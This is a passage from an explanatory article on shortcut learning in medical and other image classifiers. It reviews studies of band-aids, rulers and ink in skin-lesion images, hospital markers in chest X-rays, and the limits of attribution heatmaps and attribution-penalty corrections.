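In the second column, adding the directions pushed the model's answers towards the expected class, which is evidence that the directions affect its predictions. The recovery in the third column is less impressive than it looks, because the projection resets the component that the test altered and so should undo most of the change whatever the direction represents. At the skin network's input layer, the direction did not usefully represent band-aids, yet the projection still raised the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and used heatmaps to check what each direction captured.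 At a deeper layer, the skin model's heatmaps showed less weight on the band-aids and more on the moles.

The skin figures also come from images that the network had trained on, because the official test images had no public labels. These figures therefore don't show how much better the corrected model would diagnose new patients. Anders and colleagues state that projection does not improve generalisation by itself, because it doesn't let the model learn better features. They recommend projection as a way to estimate how well a model performs without the cue, since it takes little compute.

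A third dataset shows how such a repair can make a network look worse. The network classified photographs of faces as men or women with 94.02% accuracy, and it used shirt collars as a sign of a man. Projection at the deepest layer tested corrected 8.4% of the errors on men and 3.1% of those on women, but it also turned 0.4% of the correct answers on men and 0.9% of those on women into errors. Overall accuracy fell because there were far more correct answers than errors to begin with. As in the asthma case, the cue still worked in the test data.

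### Do heatmaps show what the model learned?

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) challenged the lesson that many people had drawn from the horse photographs. Everyone agrees that the heatmap highlighted the tag and that the tag was associated with horses. But the tag is also bright and has sharp edges, so the heatmap might have highlighted it even without that association.

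To find out, they took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of this dataset. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the cats and half of the dogs had it, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

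| Training data | AUC, watermark mostly on dogs | AUC, watermark balanced | AUC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows shortcut learning. A model that used only the watermark would score 0.80 in the first column and 0.50 in the second, so these networks had also learned something about the animals, but the watermark still caused errors. The second row shows that balancing the watermark in the training data raises the AUC by 0.10 on balanced pictures and by 0.03 on pictures without watermarks, but lowers it by about 0.03 on pictures like the original training set. Few cases with natural cues measure both the gain and the loss this clearly.

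Clark and colleagues then computed attribution maps with five methods, including both variants of LRP, and divided the average importance inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 for test pictures with the watermark and about 1 for those without it, almost regardless of whether the network had learned to use the watermark.

They expressed this as R², the share of the variation in the ratio that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the network had trained on the informative or the balanced watermark explained at most 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures.

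The researchers also reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But LRP with the ε rule now gave the watermark less importance than its surroundings, while the αβ rule still gave it more. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same watermark depending on a technical setting.

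This makes the heatmap of the tagged horse weak evidence by itself. If a bright tag is highlighted about equally whether or not the model uses it, then seeing it highlighted barely changes the odds that the model uses it. Comparing the two classifiers seems to help, since the deep network's heatmap of the same picture did not highlight the tag. But the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models, and Clark and colleagues found that the rules can give conflicting results for a watermark.

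The pasting test avoids this objection because it doesn't use attribution. It compares the classifier's outputs for two pictures that differ only in the tag. A classifier that ignores the tag will give the same output for both, however bright the tag is. The Fisher-vector classifier changed its output to "horse" when the tag was added to a picture of a car, and stopped outputting "horse" when the tag was removed from a picture of a horse. Pasting any odd object into a picture might cause errors, but that would not explain why adding the tag moved the output towards "horse" and removing it moved the output away.

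The test is limited because the published examples cover only a few pictures, and Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report pasting in a different tag for comparison. The detection rates for tagged and untagged horses extend the evidence to the whole test set. The deep network was not much better at recognising tagged horses than untagged ones, which suggests that tagged horses are not simply easier to recognise.

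Clark and colleagues' result does not rule out every use of heatmaps. They ignored whether importance was positive or negative, so their main measure could not distinguish a watermark that counted towards "dog" from one that counted against it. They also tested only one type of network, with default settings. The objection may apply less to SpRAy than to a single heatmap, because SpRAy found separate tag groups in the Fisher-vector classifier's heatmaps but none in the photographs themselves. Clustering the output of an edge detector would be a fairer comparison, but Lapuschkin and colleagues did not try it.

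The evidence for the corrections also varies in strength. Anders and colleagues often compared heatmaps of the same picture before and after a correction, which should cancel much of the effect of brightness. Their evidence is stronger for the jigsaw pattern, because they pasted it onto test pictures and measured accuracy directly.

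## Rulers and coloured patches in skin-lesion images

Photographs of moles can show many things besides the lesion, such as the band-aids in Anders and colleagues' images. Dermatologists take these pictures through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin. The Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy and the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) dominate research on automated skin analysis, according to *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019). A cue in either collection can therefore affect many models. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) lists hair, dark frames, rulers, pen marks and drops of gel in ISIC's 2020 collection, and cites earlier work in which frames and ruler marks correlated strongly with whether a lesion was benign or malignant.

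Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion when it worries them, so rulers appear more often beside cancers. Some also mark suspicious spots with purple surgical ink. Coloured patches, which some papers call band-aids and others describe as colour-calibration stickers, are associated with benign lesions. In one widely used ISIC dataset, about half of the benign images have a patch and none of the malignant ones do. ISIC pools images from several medical facilities, and the ones using patches probably sent in only images of benign lesions.

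### The ruler story

Many people know the story of a cancer detector that relied on rulers in its images. Alex (2023), in *AI and the ruler*, quotes a popular version in which attribution maps revealed that the presence of a ruler influenced the model most. Alex traced the story to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page article. Several of these researchers had helped build a Stanford classifier that became famous in 2017 for performing as well as dermatologists.

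The original passage is much more modest. Narla and colleagues wrote that their algorithm "appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and explained that images with rulers in their dataset were more likely to be malignant. The passage gives no figures and does not mention attribution maps. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay about similar AI folklore, quotes an earlier press report of the ruler problem and says it is unclear how the team detected or fixed it. The 2017 paper on the classifier does not mention rulers.

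The observation alone doesn't establish a shortcut. A classifier that ignored rulers would also call ruler photographs malignant more often, because a larger share of them show malignant lesions. Separating the two explanations requires testing the model on the same lesion with and without a ruler.

### The same lesions with and without ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, ran that kind of test with surgical ink. They used a network approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, then cropped the pictures by hand to remove the ink.

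In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network flagged, and specificity is the share of benign moles it did not flag. The last column gives specificity as a number of moles.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Benign moles flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 | 17 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 | 58 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 | 3 |

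The ink caused 41 more false alarms, each of which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and one more correct detection. The lesions were the same, so differences between patients can't explain the change.

AUC fell much less than specificity because it depends only on how the network ranks lesions. Ink raised the melanoma scores of both moles and melanomas, which left most of the ranking intact but pushed many moles over the fixed threshold for classifying a lesion as melanoma. A developer who checked only the AUC would have seen a drop of less than 0.05. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, the ranking would probably suffer more, since a marked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

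Cropping produced better results than leaving the skin unmarked, so removing the ink cannot be its only benefit. Cropping also removes other things around the lesion and makes the lesion fill more of the picture, and the test does not separate these effects. Cropping cut the false alarms from 17 to 3 without retraining.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues computed gradient heatmaps that linked the ink to the false alarms, but the comparison of the photographs would have been convincing without them. The researchers suggest that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images.

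The group later tested rulers too, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021). Winkler, Sies and colleagues superimposed several designs of scale bar on dermoscopic images and ran a marketed network on them. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but four of the designs reduced specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network flagged every benign lesion as a melanoma. Two designs also significantly lowered the AUC, from 0.953 to as little as 0.520, which is close to guessing. This is far stronger evidence about rulers than the Stanford anecdote, though it concerns a different classifier. Because the effect varied between designs, a developer who tested only one ruler could easily miss the problem.

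*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* questions whether the ink result shows a flaw. It argues that skin-cancer datasets already include marked lesions, so the network may have learned that ink signals a doctor's concern, which is useful if doctors keep marking the lesions that worry them. The same argument applies to rulers. Winkler's group made the ink uninformative by marking every lesion, suspicious or not. The essay proposes a field trial in several hospitals, with follow-up of every case, to test whether accuracy falls in practice.

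Such a trial would show how much accuracy clinics lose. But a network that relies on ink is a poor product even if its accuracy holds up, because a doctor who marks a lesion in ink already suspects it and wants an independent opinion, and the network's output partly repeats the doctor's own. As with asthma, whether the cue is spurious depends on what the user needs the prediction for.

### Penalising the wrong attributions

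Photographers can stop drawing on skin, but they can't retake the images already in an archive. One way to train on those images anyway is an attribution penalty, an extra term in the training loss that punishes a model for giving weight to parts of the input that people have marked as irrelevant. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a version that penalises gradients:

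L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual loss for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of that class. The new middle term penalises the gradient at inputs that a person has marked as irrelevant, by setting Aₙⱼ to 1 where input j of example n should not matter and to 0 elsewhere. The gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the log probabilities. The last term keeps the model's parameters θ small.

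If a single-layer model with two classes gives one pixel of a patch a weight of 2 towards "benign", and predicts "benign" with probability p, the gradient at that pixel is 2(1 − 2p). At p = 0.9 this equals −1.6, so the pixel adds 2.56λ₁ to the loss. If the model instead gave the pixel a weight of 1 and reached the same probability by putting more weight on the lesion, the pixel would add only 0.64λ₁. Training therefore favours the smaller weight on the patch, provided the lesion contains enough information to make up the difference.

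Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on planted cues. In one experiment, they added a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. Its shade corresponded to the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images, while the same design scored 96% on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised the test score to 96%. In another experiment, they combined measurements of flowers with breast-cancer records. Removing the flower measurements at test time cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 92% to 81%, but a penalised model scored almost the same with and without them.

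The penalty's strength, λ₁, is hard to choose because accuracy on held-out data that contains the same cue is misleading. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the ordinary loss. If the penalty is much larger, the model stops learning the task and does no better than guessing.

Marking images also takes work, though perhaps less than expected. On a set of tiny coloured images with two equally good rules, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the set, to switch the model from one rule to the other. When every training batch included marked images, 50 were enough.

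They also proposed a method for cases where nobody knows the cue. It trains a model, marks the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another model under that restriction, and repeats. An expert then chooses the model with the most sensible basis for its predictions. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, but some of the last models began to use the squares again.

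### The ISIC patches

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied attribution penalties to the coloured patches in ISIC images. Their method penalises the contribution of a patch as a whole. They argued against penalising gradients because a gradient describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly, and a patch in a slightly different shade is still a patch.

To calculate that contribution, they used contextual decomposition. For a chosen group of pixels S, it splits the network's output scores g(x) into two parts:

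g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

β is the part that comes from S, and γ is everything else. The method carries both parts forward through the network, splitting the result at every layer. In a one-layer model with a "benign" score of 3 × patch + 1 × lesion, and both inputs equal to 1, β for the patch is 3 and γ is 1. The training loss then becomes

L = prediction loss + λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(xᵢ, S) − t(xᵢ, S)‖₁

where t is the contribution that people think the group should make, which is zero for a patch. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences.

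The contextual decomposition penalty also takes less computation than a gradient penalty. Training on a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition needs only a small, constant amount of extra memory, and developers can freeze the early layers and retrain only the last few.

The dataset contained 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. Rieger and colleagues found the patches with a program rather than by hand. It divided each picture into regions of similar colour and picked out those that differed substantially from a typical white person's skin tone. The researchers then retrained the last layers of VGG-16 in four ways: on all the images, on only the images without patches, with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and with their own penalty.

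The table gives averages over three runs. F1 combines the share of cancers that a model detects with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
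| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

On images without patches, the new penalty raised AUC by 0.02 and F1 by 0.05. But leaving out the patch images, which needs no attribution method, raised them by 0.01 and 0.03. The remaining difference is not much larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of up to 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1).

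The gradient penalty made the model worse than no penalty. Because of memory limits, the researchers used small batches and a low learning rate for it and could not search more widely for good settings, so the comparison may be unfair. Their experiments with digits suggest that the type of cue also matters. When the cue was a grey square in a corner, the gradient penalty reached 99.0% accuracy and the researchers' own method reached 97.2%. When each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in the test, the gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%, while the researchers' method raised it to 31.0%, which is still poor but well above the 10% expected from guessing.

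Both networks have a higher AUC on all test images than on those without patches, even though one never saw a patch in training. The ordinary network scores 0.93 and 0.87, and the gap for the other is almost the same. If half of the benign test images have patches, the AUC on all images is the average of the AUC against benign images without patches and the AUC against those with them. The latter would then be about 0.99 for the ordinary network and 0.98 for the one trained without patch images. Although such a gap is usually a sign of a shortcut, lesions photographed with a patch must be easy to recognise as benign for some other reason, perhaps because they come from different patients or a different clinic.

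The test set contains no images of cancers with patches beside them, so it cannot show whether the network makes the dangerous mistake of calling such a cancer harmless. Rieger and colleagues' evidence that the ordinary network relied on patches is a set of heatmaps, which show the patches as less important after the correction. Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments are a reason for caution, since heatmaps may highlight bright patches even if the network doesn't rely on them. The change after the correction is better evidence than a single heatmap, but pasting patches onto images of cancers and testing the network on them would be better still.

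### From single fixes to a routine

Later work combined these steps into a repeatable procedure. *Reveal to Revise* (2023), by Pahde and colleagues, sets out a cycle:

1. Look for suspicious cues by clustering heatmaps with SpRAy or by visualising the concepts inside the network.
2. Label the images that contain a cue, fit a concept direction to it, and use that direction to locate the cue in each image.
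3. Correct the model with one of the two attribution penalties or with ClArC, the method of Anders and colleagues.
4. Test the corrected model on images with the cue added, and measure how much attribution the cue still receives.

The cycle repeats until step 1 finds no new cues. This is a practical stopping point, but cues that the search method can't detect may remain. Step 4 fills the gap in the ISIC patch experiment by adding the cue to test images, which creates the combinations that the original data lack.

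The labelling in step 2 could become the most laborious part, because an archive may hold tens of thousands of images. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) automates more of it. Its procedure fits a concept direction to a small set of images with the cue, then uses that direction to score the images that people labelled as clean. A high score suggests that people missed the cue in that image. With the improved labels, the procedure fits a better direction and produces a mask showing where the cue is. A developer also needs these labels to split test scores by group, so this use of a model's internals may be useful even if the developer then corrects the model by ordinary means.

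Another approach is to remove the cue by inpainting, which fills a chosen area of an image with plausible new content, such as skin where a patch used to be. A model trained on the edited images cannot learn to rely on the patch. Nauta and colleagues (2022) inpainted the coloured patches, and *MaskMedPaint* (2024) inpaints medical images with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. Unlike leaving out the images with patches, inpainting keeps all the lesions in the training set, but someone must know about the cue and mark where it is.

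*CAMEO* (2026) extends the idea to cues that fill the background. If photographers took more pictures of one diagnosis on lighter skin, a model can use the healthy skin around the lesion as evidence. It can use vignetting, the dark edge that some devices leave around a picture, in the same way. *CAMEO* uses attribution maps to guide changes to the surrounding skin while leaving the lesion untouched. The aim is to make diagnosis more even across skin tones without losing accuracy. A colour filter like the one Rieger and colleagues used would be risky here, because it identifies patches by their difference from white skin, so it could mark darker skin as a patch.

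### When the lesion itself is hidden

All of these corrections require someone to identify a cue first, and Bissoto and colleagues found reason to doubt that this is enough. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, they removed information about the lesion from the images step by step and measured how well networks could still classify them. The networks remained accurate even with the lesion hidden. No dermatologist could diagnose a lesion from such a picture, so the networks must have used something about how people took or selected the photographs.

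Like a probe, the result shows that information about the diagnosis is present in the surroundings, but a network that can see the lesion may use much less of it. The information is probably spread over many small differences in lighting, equipment and skin, and removing the rulers or patches would leave most of these in place.

Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) later tested methods for removing such biases in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, and the gains were small. According to *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, they concluded that the best existing methods could not handle the biases effectively. The gain was also small in the ISIC patch experiment, where penalising the patch raised the AUC by only 0.02, even though the patch is about as distinct as a cue can be.

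Tests within one archive may understate the benefit, though, because any cue left in the test images still helps the uncorrected model. The ink experiment avoided this problem by changing the images. The ink lowered specificity by 38 percentage points and the AUC by 0.047, about twice the gain from the patch penalty. But Rieger and colleagues measured how much better a network diagnoses when the cue is absent, while Winkler's group measured how much the cue harms diagnosis when it appears where it shouldn't.

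### Who noticed the cues

Most of the cues in skin images were visible to anyone who looked at the data. A simple colour filter can find the patches, and researchers linked frames and rulers to diagnosis by examining the images. Doctors already knew that they draw on suspicious lesions. Narla and colleagues noticed the ruler problem in their algorithm's behaviour, but did not say whether they had looked inside it. Differences in skin tone and equipment show up as gaps in accuracy between groups of patients or devices. There is no good evidence that any of these cues could have been found only by inspecting a model. Inspection was more useful for checking which of the visible objects a network used, and for correcting the network.

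*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes an account by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich of a shortcut that inspection did reveal. His team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers had photographed one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but an attribution map showed that it used the bubbles and not the insects. The bubbles were visible too, but nobody had thought of them as a cue. Dietterich advised photographing specimens in random order, which breaks the link between class and day even when nobody knows what else might differ.

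## Hospital markers in chest radiographs

Technicians taking a chest X-ray often place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. The tokens and many other details of the images vary between hospitals, and so does the share of patients with a given disease. A network can therefore predict disease by identifying where an image came from, without using any information from the lungs.

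Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much this matters. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. According to the labels, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

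Part of the difference lies in the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's images showed outpatients. The labelling differed too. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

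### Sorting patients by hospital

Zech and colleagues trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. The table shows each network's AUC on images held back from training.

| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
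| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance fell significantly outside the training hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks trained only on NIH or Mount Sinai images each did worse at the other hospital, and the network trained on both did worse in Indiana. The single-hospital networks also scored slightly lower in Indiana, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia, too few to confirm such small differences.

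The highest score, 0.931, is the most misleading. Within each hospital, the network trained on images from both hospitals did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. It scored higher on the pooled images because it could also rank patients from one hospital above patients from the other.

A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ignores everything else, has an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled images. The overall pneumonia rates show roughly why. They imply that about 91% of the pooled images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it come from the NIH. Suppose someone draws one image with pneumonia and one without:

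- About 73% of the time, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly.
- About 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital. The rule ties, which counts as half.
- About 2% of the time, the hospitals are the other way round and the rule is wrong.

The AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86.

Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients to test whether the networks used this difference. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

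| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the lowest score at its own hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. Equalising the pneumonia rates raised the Indiana AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 and lowered the internal AUC by 0.07 to 0.16. The Indiana gains are uncertain because each Indiana score has a margin of error of about 0.09, but the internal losses are clear. A developer can make this correction knowing only which hospital each image came from, without looking inside the network.

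### How a network recognises a hospital

Zech and colleagues then trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images.

They then computed activation maps, a kind of attribution map. The network's last convolutional layer divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and records how strongly each of many features appears in each cell. For the cell in row i and column j, the score for a given hospital is

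Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Bₖ Xₖᵢⱼ + B₀

where Xₖᵢⱼ is the strength of feature k in that cell, Bₖ is the weight the network gives that feature as evidence for the hospital, and B₀ is a constant. Comparing a cell's scores for the three hospitals shows how confidently that cell alone would identify the source.

The corners of the images contributed especially strongly, and maps of individual images highlighted the metal tokens. Clues also appeared across most of the image. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. Zech and colleagues suggest that differences in imaging protocol, processing or file compression leave traces across the whole image.

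These maps describe the network that identified hospitals, not the pneumonia detectors. Like a probe, they show that information about the hospital is available. The evidence that the pneumonia detectors used it comes from the five training sets with different pneumonia rates. Zech and colleagues did not report erasing the tokens and rerunning a detector, so it is unknown how much of the problem the tokens caused.

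Training on images from a single hospital does not avoid the problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

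An external test can also miss a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many images with that diagnosis show a tube. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. As with asthma in the pneumonia risk model, the cue reflects care that should come after the prediction.

### Detectors for COVID-19

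In 2020, researchers built thousands of models to detect COVID-19 in chest images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined whether such models recognised the disease or the source of the image. They suspected "worst-case confounding", in which all images with COVID-19 come from one collection and all images without it come from another. Sorting by collection would then give a perfect AUC of 1, compared with the 0.861 that sorting by hospital gave for pneumonia.

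Most developers had published instructions for building their models but not the models themselves, so DeGrave and colleagues designed a representative network and varied it to produce hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did well on held-out images from the collections used in training. Their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals, according to the Allen School. The Allen School's account does not define how accuracy was measured, so this figure is hard to compare with the AUCs for pneumonia.

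DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause in three ways:

1. They computed attribution maps. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows, the corners of the image or the diaphragm.
2. They trained generative networks to make images without COVID-19 look like images with it, and the reverse. The altered images usually fooled the original models, so the alterations must have included features that the models used.
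3. They swapped the written markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without it. The models' performance depended on the markers.

Given Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments, the attribution maps would be weak evidence on their own. Swapping the markers directly tests whether the model relies on them, but this method only works for cues that someone already suspects. The generative networks can alter anything in the picture, so they can reveal unexpected cues, but a person still has to work out which alterations mattered.

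The researchers also trained models on a second dataset, with images from a single region. They expected fewer misleading differences between images with and without COVID-19, but performance fell by a similar amount on outside data. GeekWire reported that the study found better data still prevented models from using many of the shortcuts. Janizek told Physics World that changing the data had a sizeable effect, while changing the network's design had little.

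*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a similar failure in three published COVID-19 models. All had AUCs above 0.93 on images from the collection used to develop them, but did far worse on images from other sources. Clinicians then reviewed 500 attribution maps and found that many highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy areas in the lungs typical of COVID-19.

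In all of these studies, an external test measured the failure and inspection helped explain it. Neither Zech's team nor DeGrave's produced a repaired detector. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute images with and without the disease, that clinicians help identify possible cues, and that developers audit models before using them elsewhere. They also considered inspection a necessary addition to external tests, and *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* cites this point as its reason for checking attribution maps.

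### Cropping does not remove the hospital

Dack and Dai (2025) found in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* that most of the information identifying the hospital remains after images are cropped to the lungs, the easy fix suggested by the maps of tokens and corners. They trained networks to identify which of four large public collections, three American and one Spanish, an image came from, using 100,000 images from each. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

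| What the network saw | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels | 99.0% |
| Only the outlines of the organs | 88.6% |
| Only the organs' shapes, filled in | 86.6% |

The outlines contain no text, tokens or image texture. They may reveal differences in age, sex or posture between the hospitals' patients, some of which could be medically relevant. Going from outlines to lung tissue adds about ten points, so the tissue's appearance gives further clues to its source. Image contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, are plausible clues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that both can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 detection. A developer cannot mask such a cue because it covers the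 same pixels as the disease.

### Steering networks towards the right anatomy

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks generalise better when training encourages them to focus on the medically relevant part of the image. The researchers initially assumed that they would, and that attribution maps would show the improvement.

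In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart in images from the NIH and PadChest, the Spanish collection. In the training data, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 90% of those without came from the NIH. The test data reversed this pattern. Earlier work had found that networks gave importance to patients' shoulders, so the researchers marked the edges of each image as irrelevant.

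The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the cue was whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the images with pneumonia had one view in training and the opposite view in testing. Doctors had drawn boxes around the pneumonia, and the researchers marked everything outside the boxes as irrelevant.

They compared ordinary training with five corrections. The simplest shuffled the pixels in the irrelevant area during training. Their own method, ActDiff, gave the network both the original image x and a version x′ with that area shuffled, and penalised any difference between the activations:

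L = L_class + λ‖o(x′) − o(x)‖₂

Here L_class is the usual loss for wrong answers, o(x) is the vector of activations at one layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An adversarial method with the same aim trained a second network to detect from the activations whether the background had been shuffled, and trained the first network to make that detection fail. The other two corrections, GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues, were attribution penalties on gradients in the irrelevant area.

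The table also shows how well the attribution maps matched the relevant area. The researchers selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the area contained, then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the area by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect match scores 1.

| Training method | AUC, enlarged heart | Map overlap | AUC, pneumonia | Map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
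| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Several corrections improved performance, but map quality was a poor predictor of which ones did. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC by 0.48, but its maps matched the doctors' boxes slightly less well than before. GradMask produced the best maps but did no better than guessing. On enlarged hearts, shuffling the background gave the highest AUC but slightly worse maps than ordinary training.

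Viviano and colleagues also ran the experiment on data where the hospital or view had no connection with the disease. Ordinary networks reached AUCs of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. The best correction for enlarged hearts had reached only 0.77 on the confounded data, so most of the loss remained. On the unconfounded data, ActDiff lowered the AUCs to 0.63 and 0.60. A developer who applied it as a precaution, without evidence of a shortcut, could make a sound product much worse.

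In an artificial task, by contrast, better maps went with better performance. The networks had to count crosses, and the cue was a box in a corner of the picture. The box was outside the relevant area, while the signature of a hospital or view extends into the lungs. Viviano and colleagues suggest that cues inside the relevant area may explain why their corrections only partly worked on radiographs.

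The researchers caution that their datasets were small, with 5,542 training images for enlarged hearts and 2,696 for pneumonia, and that completely reversing the cue is an extreme test. The gains may also be overestimated, because the researchers chose each method's settings using images in which the cue was reversed, and a developer who has such images has already found data on which the shortcut fails.

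### Maps as a warning at a new hospital

Attribution maps might still help a doctor spot individual mistakes. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, using two networks trained on NIH images. They examined 303,768 decisions per network at the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, and measured how strongly each decision's attribution was concentrated on the chest.

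The networks' positive disease predictions were wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the network and site. The table gives AUCs for how well two signals separated true positives from false positives in one of the networks, a DenseNet like the one Zech and colleagues used.

| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution concentrated on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
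| The network's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

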